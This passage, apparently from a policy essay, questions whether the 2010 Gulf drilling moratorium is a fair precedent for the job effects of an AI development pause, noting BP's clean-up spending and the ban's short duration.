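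The comparison has a serious weakness, because the oil spill brought a great deal of clean-up money to the region and an AI pause would bring nothing comparable. BP spent more than $8 billion on the spill response and clean-up in about three months, while spending on deepwater drilling fell by about $1 billion. Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the ban, so the ban alone may well have reduced employment. He found some evidence of losses in the industry that supports drilling, but in the Louisiana oil parishes that evidence disappeared when he used the longer period.

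The drilling ban was also short, lasting less than five months before the government lifted it on October 12. Companies had told officials that they could not keep idle rigs and crews in place through a much longer moratorium, so a year-long AI shutdown could cause the layoffs that the drilling ban did not.
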